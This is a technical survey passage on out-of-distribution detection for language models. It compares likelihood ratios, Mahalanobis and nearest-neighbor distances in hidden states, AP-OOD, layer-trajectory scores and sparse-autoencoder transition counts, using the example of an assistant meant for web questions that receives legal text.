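Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built their proxy by damaging the reference data. They worked with the DNA of bacteria, with known classes as the reference and more recently discovered ones as OOD. Raw likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626. The score turned out to depend heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a crude statistic that says little about whether a class is new. To remove its influence, they trained a second, "background" model on sequences in which they had replaced some letters at random, usually between 10% and 20% of them. Mutation destroys the distinctive patterns and roughly preserves the overall statistics. If x splits into an independent background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, the log-likelihood ratio is

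log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

where p₀ is the background model. When both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and only the semantic part remains.

This cancellation is a problem when the domain changes. Ren and colleagues define OOD as a new class, so they treat background as a nuisance. But when the input changes from web questions to leases, background features such as "shall", long sentences and defined terms are part of the signal. A second model that reproduced all of the background would cancel that part of the signal. The second model should match the reference on features common to all English and differ from it on features peculiar to web questions.

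Early work on text used crude background models. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied the ratio to requests typed into task-based dialog systems, with a background model that, according to Zhang and colleagues, learned from random combinations of words. In its tests, likelihood alone did not separate in-domain from out-of-domain requests well. Zhang and Wischik also describe a method from image research that replaces the background model with an ordinary compression program. The OOD score is the number of bits the model needs for an input minus the number the compressor needs. A repetitive contract compresses well, which raises its score and offsets the high probability that a language model assigns to repetitive text.

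### The base model as the proxy

Zhang and colleagues use an ordinary pretrained language model as the proxy, on the argument that it approximates the distribution of human language in general. Fine-tuning the same model on the reference gives an estimate of p_in. Writing θ for the original parameters and θ′ for the fine-tuned ones, and substituting into the ratio above, gives

S(x) = p_θ(x) / p_θ′(x)

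Because both models work token by token, the logarithm is a sum of differences:

log S(x) = Σ [ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_θ′(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) ]

A token lowers the score if fine-tuning made it more probable and raises the score if fine-tuning made it less probable. Words like "the" should contribute little, since both models predict them about equally well. The two models share a vocabulary, so they split the text into the same tokens.

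Their own illustration is a model fine-tuned on legal documents, with the ratio deciding whether a new document is legal. For the web-question assistant the roles are reversed, and the developer fine-tunes on the 6,000 questions in the fitting set. Continuing the invented example:

| Input | Tokens | Base model, nats per token | Fine-tuned model, nats per token | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday web question | 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −4 |
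| Legal passage | 400 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +40 |

The order is now right, both in total and per token, but only because fine-tuning made the legal passage slightly harder to predict. If the fine-tuned model's loss on the passage were 1.95 nats per token instead of 2.1, log S would be −20, below the question's −4, and the ranking would be backward again. Dividing log S by the number of tokens would correct the ranking, giving −0.05 for the passage and −0.4 for the question. The ratio therefore reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it.

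### Newsgroup posts against film reviews and other text

The main far-OOD experiments in Zhang and colleagues use 20 Newsgroups as the reference. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| OOD dataset | Contents | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | single sentences and phrases from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| RTE | short pairs of texts | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| MNLI | sentence pairs from several genres | 0.020 | 1.000 |
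| Multi30K | image captions | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that in more than 99% of pairs the newsgroup post was less probable than the film-review sentence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length. The newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE, and language models tend to give shorter texts a higher total likelihood whatever their content. This explanation is plausible, since a 300-token post at 3 nats per token totals 900 nats, and a 25-token sentence would have to average 36 nats per token to reach the same total.

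Other results in the paper fit the explanation, though this reading is an inference. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, but raw likelihood scores 0.008 with SST-2's single sentences and 0.755 with IMDB's whole reviews. In the near-OOD tests, where all the inputs are short requests, raw likelihood never ranks them backward. It scores 0.960 on ROSTD, a set of requests to a dialog system, 0.912 on SNIPS and 0.821 on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request. The ratio raises these scores to 0.994, 0.993 and 0.917. A comparison of inputs matched for length would be stronger evidence, but length is very likely the main cause.

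The same defect would make the detector look better than it is when the reference texts are web questions and the new inputs are legal documents. The questions are shorter, so total likelihood would rank almost every court opinion as more out-of-distribution than almost every question, producing an AUROC near 1. A developer who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that the detector recognizes legal text.

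The perfect scores for the ratio also need some caution, because the pairs are easy. Uppaal and colleagues had already reached between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same pairs by measuring distances in the hidden states of RoBERTa, a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues also say that far OOD in text is easy to detect. IMDB is the most informative row because a difference in length helps the ratio less there.

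The proxy can fail on spam. When only legitimate messages were used for fine-tuning, the ratio did much better than raw likelihood on the Enron emails (0.991 against 0.721) but worse on text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Using a larger Llama lowered the ratio's text-message score to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spammers' deliberate misspellings, which make the messages so unlike normal language that the base model also gives them low probability. Scanned contracts with garbled characters could cause the same problem.

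When the researchers also fine-tuned the proxy on examples of spam, the ratio rose from 0.866 to 1.000. This suggests that a developer worried mainly about legal text should fine-tune the proxy on legal text. The detector would then be specialized for law, and its performance on other text, such as medical notes, would be unknown. Zhang and Wischik also leave open how well a proxy chosen with one kind of OOD data works on others.

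### Questions, answers and the four variants

The inputs to a question-answering assistant are short, and Zhang and colleagues expected the ratio to struggle with them because a brief question carries little information. They therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer a to each question q and computed four scores:

- the question alone: S_q = p_θ(q) / p_θ′(q)
- the answer alone, without the question in front of it: S_a = p_θ(a) / p_θ′(a)
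- the pair: S_q,a = p_θ(q, a) / p_θ′(q, a)
- the answer given the question: S_a|q = S_q,a / S_q

The idea is that a specialized model gives strange answers to questions outside its field. The main experiments used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve math problems. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it wrote that 30 of the 50 states have them, converted this to 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and concluded that there are 30 plants.

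The table gives the AUROC for all four scores when the OOD data is BoolQ, the yes/no questions typed into Google. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH competition problems, and PubMedQA questions about medical research. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

| ID data | Fine-tuned for | Question | Answer | Pair | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
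| MATH | mathematics | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| CaseHOLD | law | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| PubMedQA | medicine | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

For mathematics, scoring the answer given the question worked best against BoolQ and against SQuAD 2.0, where it reached 0.69 with GSM8K and 0.74 with MATH. These results are modest. For GSM8K against BoolQ, the FPR95 was 0.93, so a threshold that caught 95% of one class would misclassify 93% of the other. A larger, 13-billion-parameter MetaMath model did slightly worse, at 0.70. Against PIQA's questions about everyday physical tasks, almost every method worked, and even scoring the question alone reached 0.98 with GSM8K.

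Shortness does not fully explain why the question score fails. If questions only carried too little information, the AUROC would be near 0.5, but it is 0.05, which means the score consistently ranks inputs in the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary word problem about a woman selling duck eggs gets the highest question score of the six shown, which marks it as the most OOD. One possible cause is that developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answers, so its probabilities for questions can drift. The drift would add up over longer questions, and GSM8K problems run to several sentences.

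Scoring the answer alone works best for the legal model, while scoring the question alone works best for the medical model. The variant that worked best on mathematics falls below chance for both models against BoolQ and PIQA. Its AUROC on CaseHOLD against PIQA is 0.0045, which means it ranks almost every pair of inputs in the wrong order.

The formula offers a possible reason, though this is again an inference. The fine-tuned model writes the answers itself, so for a given question the average of log S_a|q is

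E[log S_a|q] = −D_KL( p_θ′(a | q) ‖ p_θ(a | q) )

This is never above zero, and it is lower the more fine-tuning has changed the answers to that question. An OOD question therefore scores higher only if fine-tuning changed its answers less than it changed the answers to ID questions. That seems plausible for mathematics, where MetaMath learned to write long worked solutions. A multiple-choice question from CaseHOLD may need only a short answer, which leaves the two models little room to differ, while a question about a household task may get a whole paragraph. If so, the score depends on the answer's format at least as much as on the domain.

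Even the best result on legal text would be hard to use in practice. Scoring only the answer on CaseHOLD gives an FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) of 0.48 against BoolQ and 0.37 against SQuAD 2.0, though only 0.01 against PIQA.

### Costs and dependence on the fine-tuning data

Zhang and colleagues put the code at three lines, but the method needs two models and has to run every input through both. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can remove the need for a second full model. *Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) describes how LoRA freezes the base model and adds small trainable matrices, which developers usually merge into the main weights at deployment for speed. If the developer keeps them separate, one copy of the model can compute both probabilities, one with the matrices switched on and the other with them off. With the settings in Zhang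 and colleagues, which use matrices of rank 16 in two places per layer, the matrices add about 8.4 million parameters to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, or roughly 0.1% of the model. Scoring the answer takes more computation, because the system has to generate a reply before it can decide whether to flag the question.

Both models must also supply probabilities for the tokens of the input, which usually means running an open-weight pair beside the assistant.

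The ratio then depends on the fine-tuning data. The ratio between a chat model and its base version measures the effect of chat training, which probably included some legal questions. So although both models are often available for download, the developer has to fine-tune on the declared reference instead. If questions about deposits and speeding fines remain in those 6,000 texts, the fine-tuned model learns to predict them, and similar questions are scored as ID.

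The amount of fine-tuning also matters. If the model is barely fine-tuned, it remains almost identical to the original, so log S stays close to zero for every input and the ranking is determined by noise. Too much fine-tuning makes the model memorize its 6,000 questions, and ordinary questions from the following week then look OOD. Zhang and colleagues guarded against memorization by keeping the version with the lowest loss on held-out text, typically training for 10 to 20 passes through the data.

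Likelihood is still a reasonable first method to try when the domain changes, since Arora and colleagues found that it detected such shifts better than a classifier's confidence did.

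## Measuring distance from the reference in the model's hidden states

Texts from one source tend to produce hidden states that lie close together. If the reference texts are everyday web questions, the hidden state of a lease clause should lie outside their cluster, and its distance from the cluster can serve as the OOD score. This can work even when the model assigns the clause a high probability, which is useful because formal legal text can be quite easy to predict. The developer needs an open-weight model to access the hidden states.

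### From texts to distances

The developer runs the 6,000 web questions in the fitting set through the model and saves the vectors from one layer, often the last or the one before it. This step involves no training.

Each text now has one vector per token, and the developer has to pool these into a single vector z. BERT and similar models put a special token at the start of every text, and its vector can represent the whole. That fails for decoder models such as Llama, where a token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the first one carries no information about the rest. Developers then use the last token's vector, or the average over all T tokens:

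z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Fitting the reference means computing the mean μ of the pooled vectors and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance. But D² is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The second is larger because reference texts often lie 2 units from the mean along the first axis but almost never along the second. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

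The rescaling can make a large difference in practice. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compared the two distances on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, and the AUROC was 0.733 for Euclidean distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis. (This was a test of toxicity, so it doesn't show how well either would detect a change of domain.)

Estimating C takes a lot of data because real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. If the reference has fewer texts than the vectors have coordinates, C has no inverse. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry, which guarantees an inverse but doesn't fix a poor estimate. Even 6,000 questions are not many for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model whose vectors have 2,560 coordinates.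 Without the added constant, D² averages exactly 2,560 over the questions used for fitting, but it would average about 4,470 over new questions from the same source if the vectors were normally distributed. A threshold based on the fitting questions would therefore flag far too many ordinary questions, which is one reason to keep separate calibration data.

The nearest-neighbor score avoids the covariance matrix. It scales every vector to length 1, written ẑ, and measures the distance to the k-th closest reference text:

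S_kNN(z) = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍k₎‖

The cosine score uses the angle between vectors. A common version compares the input with the most similar reference text:

S_cos(z) = 1 − max cos(z, z_i)

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so this version ranks inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbor score does with k = 1. Neither score depends on the vector's original length, so the points (2, 0) and (20, 0), which lie in the same direction, get the same score even though their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10.

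### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

Researchers used to fine-tune a model on the reference task before measuring distances in its hidden states. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, by Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), tested whether this helped. They compared the original RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT, with versions fine-tuned to classify the reference texts. They represented each text by the first token's vector in the second-to-last layer. Averaging the token vectors gave almost identical results.

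These are the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on four of the nine dataset pairs. The fine-tuned model was trained for ten epochs on the reference data with an ordinary classification objective.

| Reference | OOD texts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE text pairs | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.996 | 0.893 |
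| Some HuffPost news categories | Other HuffPost categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

With 20 Newsgroups as the reference, the original model reached 1.000 on six of the seven OOD datasets, all except IMDB. Fine-tuning made detection worse whenever the OOD texts came from a different dataset than the reference. It helped only when both were HuffPost news, where the original model did little better than chance. The nearest-neighbor score was much better there, at 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after.

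The damage grew as fine-tuning continued. With IMDB as the reference and SST-2 as the other domain, classification accuracy barely changed between the first pass and the tenth, from 0.938 to 0.939, but the AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.893. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the reference texts, the share of SST-2 texts that the detector accepted rose from 25% to 62%.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the hidden states are arranged. In the original model, all the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with the averages of different newsgroups only about 1.5 degrees apart. A single pass of fine-tuning spreads them to about 91 degrees. The posts then form separate clusters for topics such as motorcycles and medicine, and texts from other domains fall in the gaps between them. News categories overlap before fine-tuning, so separating them helps.

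A developer who needs both a fine-tuned classifier and a good detector could freeze RoBERTa and train only a small classifier on top. In this study, that reached 61% accuracy on the newsgroups after 100 passes, against 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. Stopping full fine-tuning early is a compromise between accuracy and detection. Another option is to keep an untouched copy of the model for the detector, which takes little extra memory if the fine-tuning used LoRA matrices that the developer can switch off.

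These results influenced much of the later work, but the dataset pairs are easy to tell apart, sometimes because of superficial differences. IMDB's reviews are much longer than SST-2's sentences, so an AUROC of 0.996 on that pair may mostly reflect length. The method also used reference labels, which an open-ended assistant wouldn't have, to compute a mean for each class, and then measured the distance to the nearest mean. Distances can also rank inputs backward, as in Saghir's test on ironic tweets.

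### Larger decoder models

RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using context on both sides, while Llama learned to predict the next token. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hidden states were still useful for detection in the first Llama models (7 to 65 billion parameters), using the last token's vector. For near OOD, it took banking or travel requests from CLINC150 and treated half the intents as the reference and the other half as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance.

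| Reference | OOD texts | 7B | 65B | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Other datasets | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Other datasets | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Banking intents | Other banking intents | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Travel intents | Other travel intents | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

Far-OOD detection has no room to improve with model size. Near-OOD detection improves with size, but not steadily. The 30-billion-parameter model was no better than the smallest one on the banking data.

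Fine-tuning also harmed detection less here than in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues trained the model to write the class name as text, so the training objective was still next-token prediction. When they attached a separate classifier instead, detection got worse, much as it had in RoBERTa. The problem therefore seems to come partly from the training objective.

They favor the cosine score and argue that it works because Llama's vectors spread out in many directions. The average cosine between two CLINC150 requests was 0.9991 in RoBERTa, an angle of about 2 degrees, and 0.4731 in Llama, about 62 degrees. This spread can only be part of the explanation, because with 20 Newsgroups as the reference, the cosine score also reached 0.998 in RoBERTa, whose vectors lie in a narrow cone. In the original Llama models, cosine and Mahalanobis distance also perform almost equally well on far OOD.

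Cosine's clearest advantage is that it needs few examples. With one newsgroup post per class for both fine-tuning and reference, cosine scored 0.991. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, the same as guessing, because a single example gives no information about variance. Cosine could therefore help a developer who has only a handful of sample inputs.

Storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory also affects the distances. With SST-2 as the reference, 16-bit weights barely changed the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, but 8-bit weights lowered it from 0.991 to 0.955. A developer should fit the reference with the same compressed model that will process the live inputs.

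Barkley and colleagues dropped the class labels, which makes their test more relevant to a general assistant. They averaged the token vectors of frozen models and fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to the whole reference. They also tested ReSCOPED, a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the same vectors and measures how typical an input is of its surroundings. In one benchmark, the reference was CLINC150's supported requests and the OOD inputs were its out-of-scope requests. In the other, the reference was SST film-review sentences and the OOD inputs were text from several other datasets.

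| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The paper concludes that the choice of detector matters less as models improve, and the two detectors' results do converge in Qwen3-4B. But the results on SST, the benchmark with a change of domain, give no reason to replace a small model with a larger one. BERT with plain Mahalanobis distance beat all three Qwen models there, and a fine-tuned BERT also trained on auxiliary outside text did better still, at 0.981. Larger models helped on CLINC150, where the OOD requests resemble the reference in style.

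So the simple method also works on decoder models, at least on these pairs. It adds little computation because the detector reuses hidden states that the model has to compute anyway when it processes the prompt. The detector can then reject or redirect the input before the model generates anything. Even ReSCOPED added only about 5.4 milliseconds to Qwen3-4B on a consumer graphics card.

### Subtracting the distance to ordinary text

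Some inputs are far from the reference for reasons unrelated to their source. A rambling question with three misspelled place names is unusual, but it would be unusual in almost any collection of text. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by fitting a second mean and covariance matrix to a broad background corpus and subtracting:

RMD(z) = D²_in(z) − D²_0(z)

where D_in is the distance from the reference and D_0 the distance from the background. Both are squared.

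The method for generated text comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) applies it with 10,000 reference texts and, as the background, 10,000 texts from the web corpus C4.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the background also has its mean at (0, 0) but a variance of 4 along both axes:

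| Point | D² from reference | D² from background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| (6, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks (6, 0) as further out than (0, 1). The relative version reverses this ranking because all text, including the reference, varies equally along the first axis. The reference varies unusually little along the second axis, so a departure there is better evidence of the text's source.

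The RMD applies the likelihood ratio to hidden states. If both sets of vectors follow normal distributions, the logarithm of the ratio of background density to reference density equals half the RMD plus a constant. The RMD has the same weakness as the likelihood ratio, because the background stands in for whatever users might send. If the point at (6, 0) were a badly scanned contract that resembles neither corpus, the detector would miss it because its score would be 0.

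C4 may also be a poor background for the web-question assistant because it consists of web pages. An input could score high just because it looks more like a page than a question, as a pasted recipe would. A broad sample of what people type into assistants would cancel more of that difference.

Ren, Luo and colleagues studied models that summarize or translate an input, and they compared vectors from the input with vectors from the generated output. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked well as a detector, while perplexity had clear limits. They wanted to enable selective generation, in which a system declines to produce an output when the input looks too unfamiliar. Even a small change of source can ruin the output. In one of their examples, a model trained to summarize BBC news often responded to CNN articles, which are also English-language news, with the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

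### What an average hides

Pooling reduces a 400-token passage to a single vector, which loses some differences between texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two coordinates per token. In the reference texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In the OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate the two groups, even though their individual tokens never overlap.

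Averaging causes a similar problem when only part of an input comes from the new domain. If a user writes 270 tokens of chat and pastes in a 30-token lease clause, the clause supplies only a tenth of the tokens in the average. One remedy is to score parts of the input separately, as *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* does to find irrelevant passages in documents.

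AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from the reference. It uses a set of learned vectors w₁ to w_M, each of which produces its own weights for the tokens:

a_t = exp(β w_jᵀh_t) / Σ exp(β w_jᵀh_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s in the text. A token that points in the same direction as w_j gets a high weight, and β controls how sharply the weights favor such tokens. The method then compares the text's weighted average z_j with μ_j, the same kind of average over all tokens in the reference:

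d² = Σ (w_jᵀz_j − w_jᵀμ_j)²

where this sum runs over the M learned vectors. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and if there are as many learned vectors as coordinates, the formula reduces to Mahalanobis distance. Training adjusts the vectors to keep d² small on the reference, with a penalty that stops them from shrinking to zero.

In the toy example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. For a reference text, the products wᵀh are 2 and −2, so the first token gets about 98% of the weight and the weighted product is 1.93. The same calculation over the whole reference also gives 1.93, so d² is 0. For an OOD text, both products are 0, so d² is about 3.7 and separates the two groups.

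Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on XSUM, a set of BBC articles. These AUROCs use vectors from the input:

| OOD texts, with XSUM as reference | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.543 | 0.975 |
| Newsroom, articles from 38 publications | 0.864 | 0.738 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.999 |
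| SAMSum, casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

All three methods detect Reddit posts and dialogues well, but they differ on news from other publishers, including the CNN articles that led to the copyright summaries. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the reference, plain Mahalanobis distance also accepts 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepts 13%. On average across the four datasets, AP-OOD accepts 4.7% of the OOD texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

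The translation results are much weaker and include one of the few tests on legal text. The reference was WMT15, a collection of English–French sentence pairs, and one of the eight OOD sets came from legal documents. With vectors from the input, the AUROC on the legal set was 0.605 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.548 for nearest neighbor and 0.632 for AP-OOD. Each method accepted around 90% of the legal text at the usual threshold. With vectors from the output, AP-OOD fell to 0.574, below Mahalanobis distance at 0.642. The perplexity of the translation had an AUROC of 0.451, slightly worse than chance. AP-OOD did much better on computing text, with an AUROC of 0.956 using vectors from the input.

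A likely explanation is that WMT15 already contains official prose fairly similar to legislation, including European Parliament proceedings and United Nations documents. The result shows that an OOD set labeled "law" is not necessarily far from the reference data, though it doesn't show that legal text is hard to tell from web questions.

AP-OOD also takes more data and effort to fit than estimating a mean and a covariance matrix. The main experiments used 100,000 reference texts to train it, many more than the 6,000 questions in the worked design. However, it added much less computing time per input than running the encoder took.

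### The same geometry in a safety filter

Ganguly and colleagues instead use distances from a reference to block harmful prompts. Their reference is about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. Three embedding models each turn every prompt into a single vector. For each model, the method checks whether a new prompt falls within the neighborhoods of safe prompts, and whether safe prompts fall within the new prompt's neighborhood. Another model, fitted only on safe text, captures the normal results of these checks and scores the new prompt.

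On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, the better version of the method reached an AUROC of 0.994. At the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful posts, it flagged 2% of the safe prompts, while DuoGuard, a specialized safety model, flagged about 75%.

A domain detector should flag a harmless lease clause, while a safety filter should let it through. Yet both measure distance from a set of familiar texts, and distance alone doesn't show whether a text is dangerous or just from another domain, such as law. The paper's definition of the task doesn't separate the two, since it lists off-topic queries alongside toxic and adversarial ones as things to detect.

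The tests on specialized domains don't resolve the question. The filter scored 0.995 on harmful prompts about code and 0.998 on prompts that violated human-resources policies, but the safe prompts came from the general collections, so a detector that recognized any text about code or personnel matters would also have scored well. A fairer test would count how many harmless programming questions and harmless contracts the filter blocks. The paper's closest test uses OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look risky. There, one version of the filter had a false-positive rate of 22% at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, compared with 15% for the safety model Llama Guard 3. But those prompts vary in how sensitive they seem, not in what kind of document they come from.

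### Choosing what goes into the reference

Adding harmless contracts to the reference fixes the safety filter, but the same contracts would contaminate the domain detector's reference. Even a few can affect its results, and the size of the effect depends on the score.

If leases sit at (0, 10) in the earlier two-coordinate example, they are 20 standard deviations from the mean of the web questions. But if 2% of the reference texts are leases that the developer failed to remove from the logs, the mean moves to 0.2 on the second axis and the variance there rises from 0.25 to about 2.2. The next lease is then only 6.6 standard deviations away. It is still unusual, but a less extreme legal text could now go undetected.

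The nearest-neighbor score is more sensitive to stray texts from another domain. With k = 1, a new lease is compared only with the closest old lease, so it counts as entirely familiar. If 2% of 6,000 reference texts are leases, there are 120 of them, and the developer would need k above 120 for the kth neighbor to be a web question. But a large k would also penalize small topics that belong in the reference set. If the logs contain 40 questions about rabbits, the 121st neighbor of a new rabbit question is about something else. Uppaal and colleagues consistently got the best results with k = 1, but their reference datasets presumably contained no such stray texts.

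Reading the most distant reference texts can reveal contamination, though a nearest-neighbor search may miss a group of similar leases because they are close to each other. Searching the logs for words like "hereinafter" and "indemnify" would help find them.

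## Tracking how the representation changes from layer to layer

A Mahalanobis distance uses the vector from only one layer, but a detector can use the sequence of vectors from the first layer to the last. The vectors for a lease clause and a web question might change differently from layer to layer even if their final vectors are close.

In principle, the path through the layers adds no information, because each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, and the first layer's vectors therefore determine the rest. Tracking the path may still help in practice, because some differences may be easier to measure at intermediate layers. For example, the last layer of a decoder model has to predict the next token and may lose details of style.

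### Smoothness and volatility

An early version of the idea needs no reference texts at all. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, start from earlier findings that lower layers encode word forms and grammar, while upper layers encode meaning. They expect training to make the steps between layers smooth for familiar inputs. Their method, BLOOD, measures how much the vector at layer l + 1 would change if the vector at layer l moved slightly. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian, and the score is the sum of its squared entries:

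φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j ( ∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j} )²

If a layer doubled one coordinate and halved the other, the score would be 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. A higher score means the change from one layer to the next is less smooth, which suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

With 768 numbers per vector, the Jacobian J has 589,824 entries, so BLOOD estimates the sum of their squares instead of computing it exactly. It draws two random vectors v and w, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and computes (wᵀJv)². The expected value of this result equals the exact sum, and BLOOD averages 50 draws per layer.

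Jelenić and colleagues tested RoBERTa and a similar model, ELECTRA, on eight classification datasets, using text from a large, varied corpus as OOD data. They report that BLOOD beat other methods that need only the model's weights, and that it detected background shift better than semantic shift. This sounds promising for legal text, but their analysis also suggests that the smoothness comes from training, which mainly changes how the model processes the texts it trains on. A general assistant has probably trained on many contracts, so its layers may be smooth for leases too. The developer also can't make web questions the reference for BLOOD without fine-tuning the model on them.

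The TV score, short for trajectory volatility, does use a reference. It dates from 2024 and comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where very different problems can have the same answer and their final vectors can crowd together. The method computes a Mahalanobis distance D_l at each layer and averages the changes between neighboring layers:

TV(x) = (1/L) Σ | D_l − D_{l−1} |

A trajectory score can be calculated as the average absolute change in an input's distance from the reference between consecutive layers. An input with distances of 2, 5 and 3 scores (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, while one with distances of 10, 10 and 10 scores 0, although it is much further from the reference at every layer. A legal text that is consistently far from the reference could therefore look normal. The length of a text can also affect trajectory scores.

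### Sparse autoencoders

Neither score explains why an input looks unusual. The coordinates of a hidden state don't help much either, because a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that separates them. It rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)  and  ĥ = Uz

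ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of U is a direction in the model's vector space, called a feature, and z_i is the strength of feature i. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ | z_i |

The squared error keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to the original. The other term penalizes activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

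Many of the resulting features have a recognizable meaning, such as software updates or company acquisitions. Neuronpedia, a public catalog, provides text labels for features and records how often each one is active in general text.

### Counting transitions between features

Shaheen and Mendelson use these features to describe the path of a text through Gemma 2, an open-weight model. They use existing SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer, and they need neither fine-tuning nor OOD examples. The procedure has five steps:

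1. Encode the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Average each feature's strength over the tokens. (Using only the last token gave a less stable signal.)
3. Remove features that are very common in general text.
4. Keep the ten strongest remaining features at each layer and discard their strengths.
5. For each pair of adjacent layers, count the reference texts in which feature i is active at one layer and feature j at the next.

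The counts then become probabilities:

p(j | i) = ( C(i, j) + α ) / ( N(i) + αK )

C(i, j) is the count for the pair, N(i) is the sum of the counts for all pairs that start with i, and K is the number of features. The constant α keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. A new input has ten features at each layer, so each step has 100 pairs. The input's OOD score is the average of −log p over all pairs at all steps. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma has 26 layers and therefore 25 steps, so the score averages 2,500 logarithms.

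A toy version has two features per layer and keeps only the stronger one. Suppose that 100 web questions give these counts:

| Feature at layer 10 | "Upkeep" at layer 11 | "Cost" at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Home" | 48 | 2 |
| "Money" | 2 | 48 |

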